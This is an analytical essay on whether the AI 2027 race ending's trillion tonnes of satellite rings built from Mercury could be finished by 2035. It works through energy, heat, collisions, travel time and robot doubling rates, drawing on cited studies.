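In the race ending of *AI 2027*, robots have turned "trillions of tons" of material into rings of satellites by 2035. Taking one trillion tonnes as the lower bound makes this timeline as easy to meet as the wording allows.

The rings would need a trillion tonnes of material, which is tiny by the standards of a full swarm. Digging it up would lower Mercury's surface by an average of only about 5 millimetres. At one kilogram per square metre, the rings would cover a billion square kilometres of a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun. The whole sphere has an area of 42 quadrillion square kilometres, so the rings would catch about one part in 42 million of the Sun's light.

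That is still about 9 million terawatts. If a third of it became useful power, the rings would supply roughly 160,000 times the 18.5 terawatts that Smith says humanity used in 2019. Covering the whole sphere would take another 25 doublings and about an eighth of Mercury. It would also leave Earth in darkness unless the builders left a gap in the plane of Earth's orbit, which would let through less than 1% of the light.

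Launching even the lower bound from Earth would take nearly seven billion Starship flights, or 3.7 million a day for five years. At SpaceX's target of 10,000 launches a year, those flights would take about 670,000 years.

Launching from Mercury is far easier. At 9 megajoules per kilogram, lifting a trillion tonnes over five years takes an average of 57 terawatts, about three times humanity's energy use. If lifting uses a tenth of the power, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the whole operation would need 570 terawatts. That leaves 81 megajoules per kilogram for refining and losses, which seems reasonable, since smelting aluminium takes about 50.

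The industry would need much more than the average power near the end, because it doubles every ten weeks and so does half its work in the last ten. During those weeks it would need about 7,400 terawatts, which would take 2.5 million square kilometres of collectors. That is only a quarter of a percent of the rings' area, so the robots would have plenty of power if they started using the first satellites immediately.

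A small body would need even less energy. Eros, an asteroid that sometimes passes near Earth, weighs nearly 7 trillion tonnes. Its gravity is so weak that lifting a kilogram off it takes about 50 joules, but sunlight there is about 14 times weaker than at Mercury.

### Heat

The most serious criticism of the 31-year figure is about heat. Near the end of the schedule, the collectors beam about 10²⁴ watts to Mercury. If nine-tenths of that became heat on the planet, the surface would have to reach about 21,000 kelvin, nearly four times the temperature of the Sun's surface, to radiate it away.

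No machine could survive that. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman notes that even the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 kelvin, and most of Mercury's rock and iron at around 2,000 kelvin. If lifting the planet produces as much heat as useful work, as the post assumes, dismantling Mercury would take about 50 years at a steady 4,000 kelvin, about 840 years at 2,000 kelvin, and about 13,000 years at 1,000 kelvin, which is already hot for machinery.

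Storing the heat in the planet wouldn't help for long. By the blogger's estimate, the Sun's full output would melt all of Mercury within hours even if the heat spread evenly, and rock conducts heat so slowly that most of it would stay near the surface. Refining the material in space would help more, because only the heat from the mass drivers would stay on Mercury. If the mass drivers lost a tenth of their power as heat, the 13,000 years would fall to about 1,500.

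Thinner mirrors are the best solution. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that the mirrors would probably be iron films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stiffened by struts. Excluding the struts, a complete sphere of this film would have about a thousandth of Mercury's mass. At 1,000 kelvin, and with the blogger's assumption about waste heat, machines could lift that much material in about 22 years. The asteroid belt contains about seven times as much material as the film needs, and asteroids are easier to keep cool because they are small and far apart. What we know about heat therefore allows for a full swarm within a few decades, but not for dismantling all of Mercury in 31 years.

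For *AI 2027*'s trillion tonnes, heat is hardly a problem, since even the 7,400 terawatts of the last ten weeks would be only about 4% of the sunlight that falls on Mercury. Mercury's ordinary climate would give machines more trouble. Smith gives surface temperatures of 449°C by day and −170°C at night, and a full cycle of day and night lasts 176 Earth days. A factory near the equator would spend 88 days at a time in the dark, longer than a ten-week doubling. It could run on power beamed from orbit, or it could move to stay in sunlight, since the line between day and night travels at only 3.6 kilometres an hour at the equator.

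### Keeping the satellites apart

A swarm also has to avoid destroying itself. In Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, an astronomer who looks for signs of alien technology calculates how long abandoned swarms would last. If the satellites' orbits are random, the average time before one of them hits another is roughly

orbital period / (2π × share of the sphere covered)

For a full swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, the time between collisions is about two months. A chain reaction like Kessler syndrome could then turn the whole swarm to rubble within days. Arranging the satellites in orderly belts doesn't lengthen the time between collisions if they can still drift within each belt, because they move more slowly relative to each other but are also packed more closely together.

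A trillion tonnes of satellites would be much safer. At Mercury's distance, the formula gives about 1.6 million years between collisions for each satellite. But if each one weighed a tonne, there would be a trillion of them, a million times as many as SpaceX has permission to launch for Starmind. Without guidance, hundreds of thousands of them would collide every year. Most of these collisions should be avoidable, since every satellite would have plenty of solar power for steering and the AI could track them all. Fewer, larger satellites would be easier to track. If the guidance failed, collisions could shorten the life of the rings, but they wouldn't stop the robots from finishing the rings by 2035.

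Very thin reflectors might not need to orbit. Below about 1.5 grams per square metre, the push of sunlight can balance the Sun's gravity, so a reflector could hover in one place. The iron film above is about five times too heavy for this. Lacki (2026), in *Dust to Dust*, calls McInnes's design for such a reflector elegant, but warns that a reflector could lose its balance if its surface became less shiny or its steering wore out.

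### Getting to Mercury

In November 2026 the European and Japanese probe BepiColombo became the second spacecraft to enter orbit round Mercury (Specktor 2026, *BepiColombo ends 8-year interplanetary journey*). No spacecraft has yet made a controlled landing there. BepiColombo left Earth in October 2018 and travelled about 10 billion kilometres, flying past Earth once, Venus twice and Mercury six times. If the robots in the race ending left in mid-2030 and took the same route, they would arrive in mid-2038.

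The trip took so long because BepiColombo had to slow down. A spacecraft falling towards the Sun speeds up, and Mercury's gravity is too weak to catch it unless it slows down first. Greenwood (2026) explains in *Spacecraft reaches Mercury after eight-year, 6-billion-mile journey* that the flybys changed BepiColombo's speed using very little fuel. A ship with enough fuel could fly there directly in about three and a half months, with launch opportunities about three times a year.

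Smith puts the speed change needed to enter Mercury's orbit without flybys at 12.6 kilometres a second, compared with 2.8 for Mars. With the chemical engine used as an example earlier, a ship would have to weigh

e^(12.58 / 3.5) ≈ 36

times as much full as empty. Sending 10,000 tonnes of equipment would then mean putting at least 360,000 tonnes into Earth orbit, or about 2,400 Starship loads. The true number would be higher, because this leaves out the propellant for leaving Earth orbit and for landing on a planet with no air to slow the ship down. A robot economy that could launch 10,000 Starships a year could still manage it, and better engines would reduce the number of flights. But a ship that just missed a launch window in mid-2030 would reach Mercury only around the start of 2031.

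Partly because of this difficulty, Smith, who wrote the study as an undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh, proposes building the swarm at Mars instead. Robots and people would make 5.5 billion mirrors on Mars and launch them into orbit around it. The mirrors would focus sunlight onto power stations on the ground, which would beam the energy to Earth. The swarm would match humanity's energy use within 50 years of starting construction. Armstrong and Sandberg's loop would pass that level in under 11 years, so the two estimates differ by a factor of nearly five even for a very small swarm.

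Some of Smith's reasons for choosing Mars, such as its milder temperatures and the possibility of human labour, would matter less to an AI with robots. The study also seems to have confused the length of Mars's year, 1.88 Earth years, with its distance from the Sun, which is 1.52 times Earth's. Sunlight at Mars is therefore about 15 times weaker than at Mercury, not 23 times, though that is still a large disadvantage. Launch windows to Mars also open only about every two years, so missing one would use up nearly half the time available in the race ending.

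### What would have to be true for 2035

Energy, heat and collisions would all allow a trillion tonnes by 2035. The difficulty is how fast the machines would have to multiply. Growing from 10,000 tonnes of equipment to a trillion takes

log₂(10¹² / 10⁴) ≈ 27 doublings

or one every ten weeks for five years. If the equipment landed at the start of 2031, the robots would have only four years and would need to double it every eight weeks. The table shows when they would finish at other rates.

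| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Rings complete |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Roughly the limit for existing methods on Earth | 2057 |
| 8 months | Later growth assumed by Metzger and colleagues | 2048 |
| 4 months | Fast end of Binder's estimate for redesigned factories | Late 2039 |
| 10 weeks | Rate needed if the robots had a full five years | Early 2036 |
| 8 weeks | Rate needed after allowing for the trip | Early 2035 |
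| 4 weeks | Highly advanced machines | Early 2033 |

The yearly rate in the first row is also *AI 2027*'s estimate for an early robot economy without outside trade. *AI 2027* suggests that the doubling time might "eventually" fall to a few weeks. The rings depend on this happening on another planet by about 2031.

The calculation treats the rings as all machinery. In practice most of the mass would be simple reflectors or panels, which might be much quicker to make than another factory. If the robots could make 100 times their own weight in satellites each year, they could spend three years multiplying to 10 billion tonnes and the fourth building the rings. They would need only 20 doublings, but in less time, so each would still have to take about eight weeks.

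Sending more equipment helps only a little more. Starting with a million tonnes instead of 10,000 would lengthen the required doubling time from eight weeks to ten and a half, and would take at least 240,000 Starship flights.

Accelerating growth is a more realistic way to meet the date. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, as in one of Forethought's estimates for robots, the first doubling could take about eight months. At the start of 2034, a year before the deadline, the robots would have only 640,000 tonnes of machinery. They would have to make nearly all of the trillion tonnes in the final year, and by the end their machines would be copying themselves in about a day.

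The machines on Mercury would also have to make almost every part they used. If even 1% of their mass had to come from Earth, a trillion tonnes of machines would need 10 billion tonnes of imports, which would fill nearly 70 million Starships, not counting propellant for the trip. Mercury's crust has plenty of silicon, aluminium and magnesium but is only about 1% iron, so the first machines would need designs that use little steel. A chip plant would have to copy itself as fast as the mines did, or the AI would have to design machines that needed hardly any chips.

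Engineers would have almost no time to find mistakes. If a fault appeared only after six months, machines doubling every eight weeks would already have built three more generations with the same fault. If the robots stopped for six months to fix it, they would then have to double every seven weeks to stay on schedule. A superintelligence could catch many faults by testing its machines in hot vacuum chambers on Earth before leaving, but it would have to start by 2029, while the robot economy was still filling its special economic zones.

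Machines made from today's kinds of motors, gears and bearings are unlikely to copy themselves, along with all their mines and chip plants, every eight weeks. Nanotechnology is more likely to reach that speed. Forethought places it in a stage after robots, when physical labour might double in days or weeks. For the rings to be ready by 2035, the AI would need working nanotechnology on Mercury by about 2031, three years after the first special economic zones open.
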